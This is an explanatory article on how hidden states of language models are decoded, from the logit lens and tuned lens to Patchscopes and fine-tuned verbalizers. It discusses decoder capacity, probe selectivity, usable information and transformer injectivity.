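# Decoder capacity in reading language-model activations, from the logit lens to fine-tuned verbalizers

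## How hidden states are read out, and what makes one readout more powerful than another

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Between the input text and the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, which contain the information it has derived about the text so far. People can't read these numbers directly, so to find out what a model has represented at some stage, they use a readout, a procedure that turns an activation into words, a label or a longer text. Some readouts are little more than a matrix multiplication, while others are entire language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Different readouts often give different answers about the same activation. This matters because claims about where in a network a fact first appears, or about a goal that a model never mentions in its replies,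 often depend on a readout.

### From text to hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "United States" is typically two. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, the hidden size is 4,096. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with two parts. The attention module moves information between token positions, so the vector at "States" can reflect the "United" before it. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately and retrieves much of the factual knowledge stored in the model.

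Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Leaving normalization aside, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention module has made its addition. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The hidden state at layer 10 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that the first ten layers have contributed at that position.

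After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the product gives each token a score, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training optimizes only the scores computed from the final state, so an earlier state, such as the one at layer 10, may hold the same information in a quite different arrangement.

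The numbers in all these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed, even while researchers train something attached to it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes how it behaves. It can change every weight, or keep the original weights fixed and train an adapter, a set of small extra matrices that add a correction to the large ones.

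### One hidden state, two answers

Multiplying a model's layer-10 hidden state at "States", in a sentence that mentions the United States, by the unembedding matrix might give the highest scores to token fragments unrelated to money. But if the same vector is put in place of the "x" in a new prompt, "The currency of x is", a frozen copy of the model might continue with "dollar". Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind in *Patchscopes*. Their worked example puts the state at "States" into "The largest city in x", and country currency is one of their tasks. The two results in the currency example leave open whether layer 10 encodes the currency.

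Layer 10 may encode "dollar" in a form that the unembedding matrix can't read. But it could just as well encode only the country the sentence is about, and the frozen model could have supplied the currency from what it learned in training. The vector may even have had almost no effect, because "dollar" is a fair guess after "The currency of" whatever comes next. Inserting a state taken at "Japan" would test this last possibility, since a guess made without using the vector would still be "dollar". But an answer of "yen" wouldn't show whether the layer encodes the currency or only the country, because the model would produce "yen" in either case.

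Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after insertion can add information, and that a successful extraction does not mean the state holds the attribute explicitly. Their procedure does exclude help from the original sentence, because the vector is inserted without it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. A probe may show that a property can be computed from a representation without showing that the representation encodes it. The jumbled output from the unembedding matrix is not conclusive either, because a readout can fail to recover information that is present.

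The vector is identical in both runs. What differs is the decoder, the part of the readout that does the translating, and in particular its capacity: how much it can do with an activation. (The literature has no settled name for the two models involved. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the decoder the "target model", while papers on fine-tuned decoders use the same phrase for the inspected model, the one whose activations they read.)

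### The parts of capacity

Five readouts cover most of the range. The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The tuned lens, introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), first passes the state through an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) trained separately for each layer. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), replaces this map with a matrix for each layer that holds the layer's average first-order effect on the final state. A Patchscope inserts the state into a frozen model's pass over a separate prompt and uses the text the model then generates as the reading. A fine-tuned verbalizer is a language model trained further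 to take activations as input and describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a broad mixture of questions and called them activation oracles.

| Part of capacity | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Patchscope | Fine-tuned verbalizer (Activation Oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | None | A matrix and a constant vector per layer | None; a matrix per layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts | None in the basic form | An adapter on all linear layers, or every weight |
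| Computation after the activation enters | Normalization and one matrix | An affine map, then the logit lens | One matrix, then the logit lens | Every layer above the insertion point, for each token written | Nearly every layer, for each token written |
| Knowledge in the decoder's weights | Which directions match which tokens | The same, plus learned links from each layer to the final output | The same, plus the average effect of the later layers | All that a pretrained language model stores | The same, plus what fine-tuning adds |
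| Training objective | None of its own | Match the model's final output distribution | None of its own | None beyond ordinary pretraining | Answer questions about activations; predict nearby tokens |
| Activations received | One | One | One | Usually one | One to 50 in training; a whole prompt in some tests |
| Attempts | One ranked list per layer and position | One ranked list per layer and position | One ranked list per layer and position | One text per prompt and insertion layer | One text per question, or several samples |

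**Trained parameters** let a decoder adapt to the format of the activations, but they also learn regularities that don't depend on the particular activation. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) kept a language model frozen and trained only a small map that prepares each activation for insertion into the model. About 85% of the improvement in loss came from a single learned vector that the map adds to every activation. Because this vector is always the same, it cannot distinguish "States" from "Japan". It shifts the input towards something the frozen model can describe, and any differences between descriptions must still come from the activation.

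A language model differs from a matrix in its **computation after entry**. A matrix combines the components of a vector in the same way for every input, while a stack of layers can relate the vector to the words of a new prompt and retrieve a fact relevant to both. The amount of computation depends on where the state is inserted. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the logit lens is a Patchscope that inserts the state at the last layer, where only the unembedding remains. A state inserted after layer 5 of a 32-layer model passes through the remaining 27 layers, which run again for each token of the answer. Activation Oracles on open models insert activations at layer 1, so nearly all the layers can process them.

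A decoder's **stored knowledge** can grow while the procedure stays the same. In some of their tests, Ghandeharioun and colleagues move states from a 7-billion-parameter model into a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family because the larger model can express more. If the larger decoder names a currency and the smaller one fails to, the difference comes from the decoders, since both read the same layer. The layer may have held the currency, or only enough information for a model with more knowledge to work it out.

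**The training objective** determines which answers count as correct. If the sentence continues "The United States has", a tuned lens at "States" scores well for producing "has" at every layer, and "dollar" counts as a mistake whatever the layer contains. Belrose and colleagues consider this an advantage because training a lens to match the model's own output, rather than correct labels, does not reward it for learning things the model has not. The Jacobian lens has no such target, and it averages effects on the current position and all later ones. Karvonen and colleagues train on about a million examples, of which 600,000 involve predicting the tokens before or after the activations, 336,000 are yes-or-no classifications, and 64,000 are questions about a model's instructions. This training rewards correct answers however the decoder reaches them.

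One such route depends on **the number of activations received**. A decoder given a single vector at "States" has little information beyond that vector. A decoder given the activations at every position may be able to reconstruct the prompt and answer from the text, a shortcut known as text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues supply only one activation in two thirds of their classification training examples, because many of the tasks can be solved by text inversion when the decoder has the full sequence. Their tests on models with secrets nonetheless mostly use the full sequence. When a lens reads one position and a verbalizer reads twenty, a gap between their scores reflects the difference in input as well as how well each translates activations.

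**The number of attempts** a decoder gets is more a property of the scoring rule than of the decoder. In their attribute tests, Ghandeharioun and colleagues count a Patchscope as correct if the answer appears within 20 generated tokens for any insertion layer, whereas the linear probe they compare it with gets a single guess. Suppose the correct answer is "dollar" and a decoder writes it by luck in 3% of runs. Over 32 independent runs, one per insertion layer, the chance of at least one lucky hit is $1 - 0.97^{32}$, or about 62%. Runs at neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still be substantial.

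Lenses can have many attempts as well. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues counted a success when a concept topped the Jacobian lens's list at any layer and any position. This generous rule added few false successes, because it gave a rate near zero when the relevant instruction was absent. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test and kept the one that did better on validation prompts. In another test, they passed ten sampled descriptions to an investigating agent. Pepper and colleagues had the tightest controls. They allowed every method six candidate descriptions per vector and used separate random seeds to choose the best candidate and to score it.

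### Why a parameter count does not rank the readouts

Trained parameters are the easiest part of capacity to count, but they are only part of it. For a model with hidden size 4,096 and 32 layers, the logit lens trains no parameters. A tuned lens trains a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each layer, or about 16.8 million parameters. Over 32 layers that is 537 million, although only one layer's 16.8 million act on any given hidden state. The total would be far larger if Belrose and colleagues had trained a new unembedding matrix for each layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at the low end for the models they study, each matrix would have about 205 million entries. A Jacobian lens stores almost exactly as many numbers as a tuned lens, but it computes them by averaging derivatives and trains none. A Patchscope also trains none, but it uses billions of frozen weights.

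Activation Oracles fall in between. Karvonen and colleagues use a low-rank adapter of rank 64 on all linear layers of their open models. Instead of a full 4,096 × 4,096 correction, such an adapter trains two thin matrices, 4,096 × 64 and 64 × 4,096, with 524,288 numbers between them. Each layer has several matrices to correct, some of them larger, and the total for Qwen3-8B is about 175 million. This is consistent with an adapter for a related Qwen3-8B verbalizer that thejaminator posted on Hugging Face as *qwen-hook-layer-9*, which takes up 698 MB, or about 175 million numbers at four bytes each. Qwen3-8B has the same hidden size of 4,096 but 36 layers, so a tuned lens for it would train about 604 million numbers.

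The tuned lens has more than three times as many trained weights as the Activation Oracle, although it can only rank tokens, while the oracle answers questions in sentences. The logit lens and the Patchscope both have zero trained weights, yet they gave different readings about the dollar. Counting frozen weights too would separate those two, but it would give a Patchscope and an Activation Oracle on the same model almost the same count and miss the difference that fine-tuning makes. The count can also vary within a method, since Karvonen and colleagues trained every weight of the decoder in their version for Claude Haiku 3.5.

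Adding parameters does not reliably improve a readout, even within a single design. Pepper and colleagues trained two maps on activations for Wikipedia topics: a full affine map with 16.8 million parameters, and a scaling factor plus a vector, with 4,097. On new topics, the large map led to the right topic 93.7% of the time and the small one 79.4%. They then applied both maps to directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many recurring components, and checked how often text written from a description activated the component it described. This happened 22.1% of the time with the large map and 39.3% with the small one.

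## What theory says a more powerful readout can prove

Well before Patchscopes and verbalizers existed, researchers argued about how much of a probe's reading comes from the probe itself. A typical probe takes the vector at one word and predicts the word's part of speech. If it is right 97% of the time, the vectors may encode parts of speech. But the probe may instead have learned the task from its training examples and used the vectors only to identify the word.

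### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels, but gives each word in the vocabulary one label at random. If "dog" gets label 17, it has that label in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

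They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer therefore added only 0.1 points on parts of speech but more than 21 points on the control task, where accuracy reflects memorization. Shrinking the layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did not help.

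Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because probes can identify words more easily there.

Comparing a probe's results with those on random labels still exposes false positives in transformers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a two-layer perceptron trained to read answers from the residual streams of six language models. On a task about the colours of objects, the correct token was among the probe's top ten in 82% to 88% of cases. With random labels the figure was 88% to 99%, so the result with the real labels was not evidence that the models encoded colour.

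Control tasks work less well when the decoder is a language model. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) kept GPT-2 frozen and trained only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, to make the model name a word's part of speech. It scored 94.3% on the real task and 74.5% on the control task. The difference between these scores, called selectivity, was 19.8 points, well below the 40.8 of a linear probe, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the trained prefix.

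But when they reset GPT-2's weights to random values, the prompted model's real-task accuracy fell to 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% it would get by always guessing the most common tag. The linear probe still reached 38.8%. Control accuracy also fell sharply, to 7.7% for the prompted model. Much of the capacity to memorize random labels had therefore come from the pretrained network rather than the trained prefix. Control-task accuracy depends on the representation as well as the decoder, so it does not isolate the decoder's contribution.

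### Why an unlimited decoder measures only the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the preference for weak probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state $h$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(h;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Researchers can't compute $H(Y \mid h)$ directly, but a probe's expected log loss (the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) is never below it. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest expected loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no reason to limit a probe's capacity or penalize it for memorizing, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

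This definition has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. The hidden state is a deterministic function of the input text $X$, and processing a text can't add information about a label. This is the data-processing inequality:

$$I(h;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

If different inputs always produce different states, some function can recover the text from its state, so the state and the text carry the same information about the label. A perfect probe would then get the same score on any layer that preserves the input, however the network had organized the information. That score would measure how well the text predicts the label, which is a property of the language rather than the layer.

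Real probes fall well short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 perceptrons for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, the probe on BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences, left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, while a probe on simple word vectors, which ignore context, left only 0.23 bits. Under their assumption that every BERT state is unique, BERT's states contain at least as much information as the word vectors, because the state determines the word. The BERT probe must therefore have missed some of that information. They concluded that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, but didn't define a measure of this.

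Uniqueness was only an assumption in 2020, but *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. The theorem concerns the final-layer state at the last token of a prompt. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, real-analytic components (a strong form of smoothness), and initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, after any fixed number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, every prompt has a different state with probability one.

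The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution almost never hits. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They then show that gradient descent can't move a continuous distribution of weights into a set of measure zero, so training doesn't make the two states identical.

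The guarantee can fail if two tokens have identical embeddings, or if the model rounds its numbers or uses non-smooth activation functions. In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in about five billion pairs of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, both above the collision threshold of one millionth. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the theory to the last-token state at each layer separately. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

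In these models, a state depends only on the text up to its own position. The layer-10 state at "States" therefore determines the words "The United States", but nothing after them. Those words determine the currency, so an unlimited decoder would read "dollar" from this state. It would also read "dollar" at layer 1, along with the capital and the number of letters in the country's name.

Injectivity guarantees that a correct reconstruction of the text exists, but according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues give an exact algorithm that uses the states at every position. They conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true of information about the input, but it doesn't show whether the model has worked out the currency by layer 10.

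Experiments that intervene on hidden states face the same problem. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers using causal abstraction swap parts of the network's hidden states and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires a map from parts of the state to variables in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under assumptions that include injectivity at every layer, an arbitrarily complex map can perfectly match any algorithm to any network. Its experiments found near-perfect matches even in networks with random weights.

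### Information relative to a decoder

An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but it is of little use to a reader without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the reader. They start with a family $V$ of functions that the decoder may use. Each function $f$ receives either a state $h$ or no input, written $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every possible label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any function in the family can achieve:

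$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right] \qquad H_V(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right]$$

Usable information, which they call V-information, is the difference:

$$I_V(h \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid h)$$

If $V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require "optional ignorance", which means that if a decoder in $V$ can make a prediction from some state, $V$ must also contain a decoder that makes the same prediction whatever the state. This ensures that usable information is never negative.

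A small example shows how much depends on $V$. Suppose $h$ consists of two independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and $Y$ is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Without $h$, either answer is equally likely, so $H_V(Y)$ is 1 bit. A linear decoder computes a score $s = c + w_1 a + w_2 b$ and converts it into a probability that $Y$ is 1. Whatever the weights are, the scores satisfy

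$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

The decoder needs low scores for the two cases on the left, where $Y$ is 0, and high scores for the two on the right, where $Y$ is 1. But the totals must be equal. Because log loss is convex, the decoder does best by setting every score to zero and giving each answer a probability of one half. The uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the linear family gets $1 - 1 = 0$ bits of usable information. (Accuracy would hide this failure. A linear rule that answers 1 unless both bits are 0 is right in three of the four cases.)

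A two-layer decoder can compute $u = \max(0, a+b)$ and $v = \max(0, a+b-1)$, then combine them as $u - 2v$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, and so equals $Y$. With large enough weights, the loss gets as close to zero as desired, so the usable information for this family is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

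Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ are part of the input, and that a later layer computes their XOR and stores it in its own direction. A linear decoder extracts 0 bits from the input and 1 bit from the later layer, because that layer has done the computation the linear decoder couldn't do. Later layers can therefore hold more usable information than the input, even though the data-processing inequality prevents them from adding mutual information. A two-layer decoder extracts 1 bit from each, which would place the XOR at the input, before the model has computed anything. The two decoders give different results for where $Y$ first appears, although each correctly measures what its own family can extract.

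A larger family finds more usable information here, but in other cases it can find less. Enlarging $V$ never raises $H_V(Y)$ or $H_V(Y \mid h)$, but usable information is the first minus the second, so it falls when the first drops by more. Suppose the answer is "dollar" 90% of the time and "yen" otherwise, and the state reveals which. A crude decoder can only give one answer a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Its uncertainty is 0.677 bits without the state and 0.014 bits with it, so it gets 0.663 bits of usable information. A more flexible decoder that can output any probabilities has an uncertainty of 0.469 bits without the state, because it can give "dollar" a probability of 90%, and zero with it. The usable information has fallen to 0.469 bits, although the predictions are better both with and without the state.

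### Pretrained decoders and the right baseline

A pretrained language model used as a decoder removes much of the uncertainty about the answer before it receives any activation. Suppose a test covers 16 countries that each have their own currency and appear equally often. A decoder that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens starts with 17 bits of uncertainty. A language model that reads "The currency of x is" and narrows the answer to the 16 currencies has 4 bits left. The prompt and the model's pretraining supplied the other 13 bits, so a fair measure of what the activation contributes should start from 4 bits.

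Even if the activation removes all 4 bits of uncertainty, it may encode only the country. The baseline must also include the input text to separate what the inspected model has computed from what the decoder can infer.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to handle a baseline $B$:

$$I_V(h \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h)$$

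Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline together with the hidden state, and another on the baseline together with a vector of zeros. The difference in performance estimates what the state adds to the baseline. Scoring the state and the baseline separately and subtracting can give a different result. For example, a representation might record a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. On its own it would score worse than a plain word vector, but conditional probing would still measure its contribution, because it supplies exactly what the word vector lacks.

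Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout, but their findings about layers changed with the choice of baseline. In ELMo, when they scored the layers and the word vectors separately, the first layer had 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech beyond the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, separate scoring suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. After conditioning on the word vectors, they found that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information that depends on context remains accessible much deeper in the network.

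For a decoder that answers questions about activations, the corresponding quantity is

$$I_V(h \to Y \mid Q, X)$$

where $Q$ is the question and $X$ is the input text. It measures what the activation adds for a decoder that can already read both. In the currency example it is close to zero, because a language model that reads "The United States" and a question about its currency can answer "dollar" unaided. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 82% of such questions from the text alone, against 79% for a fine-tuned decoder reading its activations.

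If the result is near zero, this question can't be used to tell whether layer 10 contains the currency, because the decoder would give the same answer either way. The quantity can be well above zero if the inspected model has learned facts that the decoder has not, or has finished a calculation that the decoder can't do. Li and colleagues call this privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its input or by prompting it.

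Privileged information in this sense exists only relative to a decoder with limits. An unlimited decoder could never find any, because the family of all functions includes the inspected model itself, so the decoder could compute every hidden state from the text.

Optional ignorance can also fail in practice. The frozen model in a Patchscope can't simply ignore the activation, so a vector in an unfamiliar format may cause an error on a question the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The measured contribution of the activation can then be negative, which reflects how the vector was inserted more than what the layer contains.

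### What a success or a failure supports

Suppose a linear probe, trained on pairs of hidden states and currencies, outputs "dollar" at layer 10. If each country has its own direction in the hidden state, the probe could have memorized a table of countries and currencies, just as it memorizes random labels in a control task. Testing the probe on countries not in its training data makes this explanation much less likely. This test helps little when the readout is a pretrained language model, because the model already has the table. The logit lens can't memorize a table because it involves no training.

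Usable information measures only how well the best function in the family can predict the labels, so it doesn't penalize memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a measure that does, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A long table takes more bits to describe than a single direction that works for every country.

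Once a control has ruled out memorization, success with a low-capacity decoder shows that the label is available in a simple form at the layer being read, and that the decoder did little of the computation. It doesn't show that the model uses the information.

When a low-capacity decoder fails to find information, that is weak evidence that the information is absent, as the XOR example shows. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a real case, in which a nonlinear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports another case with function vectors. These are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, the vector steered the model but the logit lens couldn't read the answer. The two-layer perceptron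 could read it in five of those.

When a high-capacity decoder succeeds, the activation and the decoder together are sufficient for the answer. To attribute the answer to the inspected model, researchers need to show that the same decoder does worse when given only the question and the text. Even then, the layer may hold only the information needed to compute the answer. A two-layer decoder can compute the XOR of $a$ and $b$ from a layer that stores only $a$ and $b$, so its success doesn't show that the model has combined them.

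A powerful decoder can fail even when the information is present. If the answer follows from the input, injectivity means that the state almost certainly determines it. The decoder may have had too little training data, like the Turkish probe, or it may not recognize the format. $H_V(Y \mid h)$ is defined by the best function in the family, whereas an experiment tests only the functions that training finds. A failure is more informative if the same decoder can read comparable facts from the same layer. It then suggests that the fact it missed is harder for that decoder to extract there, though not that the layer lacks it.

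## Evidence from next-word prediction: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens both turn a hidden state into a next-token prediction, as if the model had stopped computing at that layer. The tuned lens differs only by adding a trained affine map for each layer. Any difference between their predictions at a layer must come from this map, so comparing them shows the effect of a small increase in decoder capacity.

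### The logit lens in GPT-2

Let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, from its attention module and its MLP together. In a model with $L$ layers, the final state is the state at layer $\ell$ plus all the later additions:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

The logit lens sets the later additions to zero and treats what remains as the final state, with $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix:

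$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

This works only if the intermediate state is already in the format that the unembedding matrix was trained to decode. That is plausible because layers only add to the residual stream, so a direction that represents a token can keep its meaning across many layers.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. In the 48-layer version, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible but wrong words, and the later layers improved on these. After "model with 175", for example, one intermediate prediction was "million", where the text continues with "billion". Belrose and colleagues write that the predictions converged roughly monotonically to the final answer. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms a fairly good prediction by the middle of the network and refines it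 in the remaining layers. The current input token was almost never the top prediction, even in early layers, which suggested that the model converts its input into a prediction almost immediately.

Two further tests by Belrose and colleagues, neither of which uses a lens, support the view that the model refines its prediction gradually. In Pythia 6.9B, an open 32-layer model, they compared each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At every layer, the update pointed away from the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities were small, never above 0.05 in magnitude, but far larger than chance would produce between random vectors with as many dimensions. They also removed layers one at a time, and only removing the first did much damage.

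### Where the logit lens fails

The method did not carry over well to other models. Belrose and colleagues ran the logit lens on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an early open alternative to GPT-3, using a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. The lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even though they used a version that nostalgebraist had repaired for GPT-Neo by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation.

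In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This could mean that these models keep their input while GPT-2 discards it. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) gives a different explanation for a similar pattern in Mamba, a recurrent language model. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into scores, so its earliest states decode to their own tokens. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-2 also shares its matrix and rarely showed the pattern.

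The logit lens is also biased, in the sense that it systematically favours some tokens over others compared with the final layer. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text, once with the lens ($q_\ell$) and once at the final layer ($p$). They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

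$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, by only 0.0068 bits.

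Anyone who knew the bias at layer 10 could predict, before seeing the text, which way the probabilities would move by the last layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore warn against treating successive logit-lens predictions as a model updating its beliefs on new evidence, since a rational agent's beliefs don't move in a direction known in advance.

Both failures come from representational drift, in which a model represents the same features differently at different layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how the components of the vector vary together, and found that the matrices of two layers are less similar the further apart the layers are. The final layer often differs sharply from those before it. A few components also have extremely high variance and appear only in some layers. In Pythia 12B, two of these outlier dimensions emerge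 at layer 4 and dominate the covariance in later layers. If the logit lens depends on the presence or absence of such a dimension, its predictions can be poor even at a layer that holds the relevant information.

### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues arrived at the tuned lens by making two changes. The first concerns the later layers' additions, which the logit lens sets to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, leaving it out shifts the state away from anything the final normalization normally receives. A learned constant vector $b_\ell$ can stand in for this average addition:

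$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A constant can't correct for drift, however. Suppose layer 10 stores "dollar" along a direction $u$, while the row for "dollar" in the unembedding matrix points along a perpendicular direction $w$. Whatever the state's component along $u$, it adds nothing to the score for "dollar". Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which can map $u$ onto $w$:

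$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is called a translator. Training keeps the model frozen and minimizes the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million in all, mostly from the validation data of the model's pretraining. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

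Belrose and colleagues scored both lenses by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means a predictor is as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among ten tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens across the models they tested, and its results varied less between independently trained models. On the GPT-Neo passage, it gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens had failed. Paulo and colleagues found the same advantage at every layer of the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV, and perplexity fell steadily with depth.

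A translator trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. In Pythia 12B, the increase was smaller when the two layers had more similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78), which fits the idea that the translator mainly corrects for drift. Translators also still work after the model is fine-tuned. When Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, the divergence from Vicuna's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general web text. On conversations, they found no significant difference from translators trained on Vicuna itself.

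The tuned lens's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of input. Models that accept images convert them into visual tokens, which occupy positions in the sequence as words do. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on these positions for four pairings of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pairing and did worse on the other three. The small training set, about 1.15 million visual tokens, may partly explain these results.

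### What the training target rules out

The KL divergence for a single prediction splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 q(v) \; - \; H(p)$$

The second part, the entropy of the model's own prediction, does not depend on the lens, so minimizing the divergence is the same as minimizing log loss on tokens drawn from the model's predictions. In terms of usable information, a tuned lens estimates $H_V(Y \mid h_\ell)$, where $V$ is the family of affine maps followed by the model's own unembedding, and $Y$ is the token the model would produce, whether or not it is correct.

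Suppose a model wrongly completes "The currency of Ecuador is" with "peso" (the country uses the US dollar). A tuned lens scores well by predicting "peso", while a probe trained on correct answers scores well only by predicting "dollar". Belrose and colleagues therefore expect the lens not to learn information that the model lacks.

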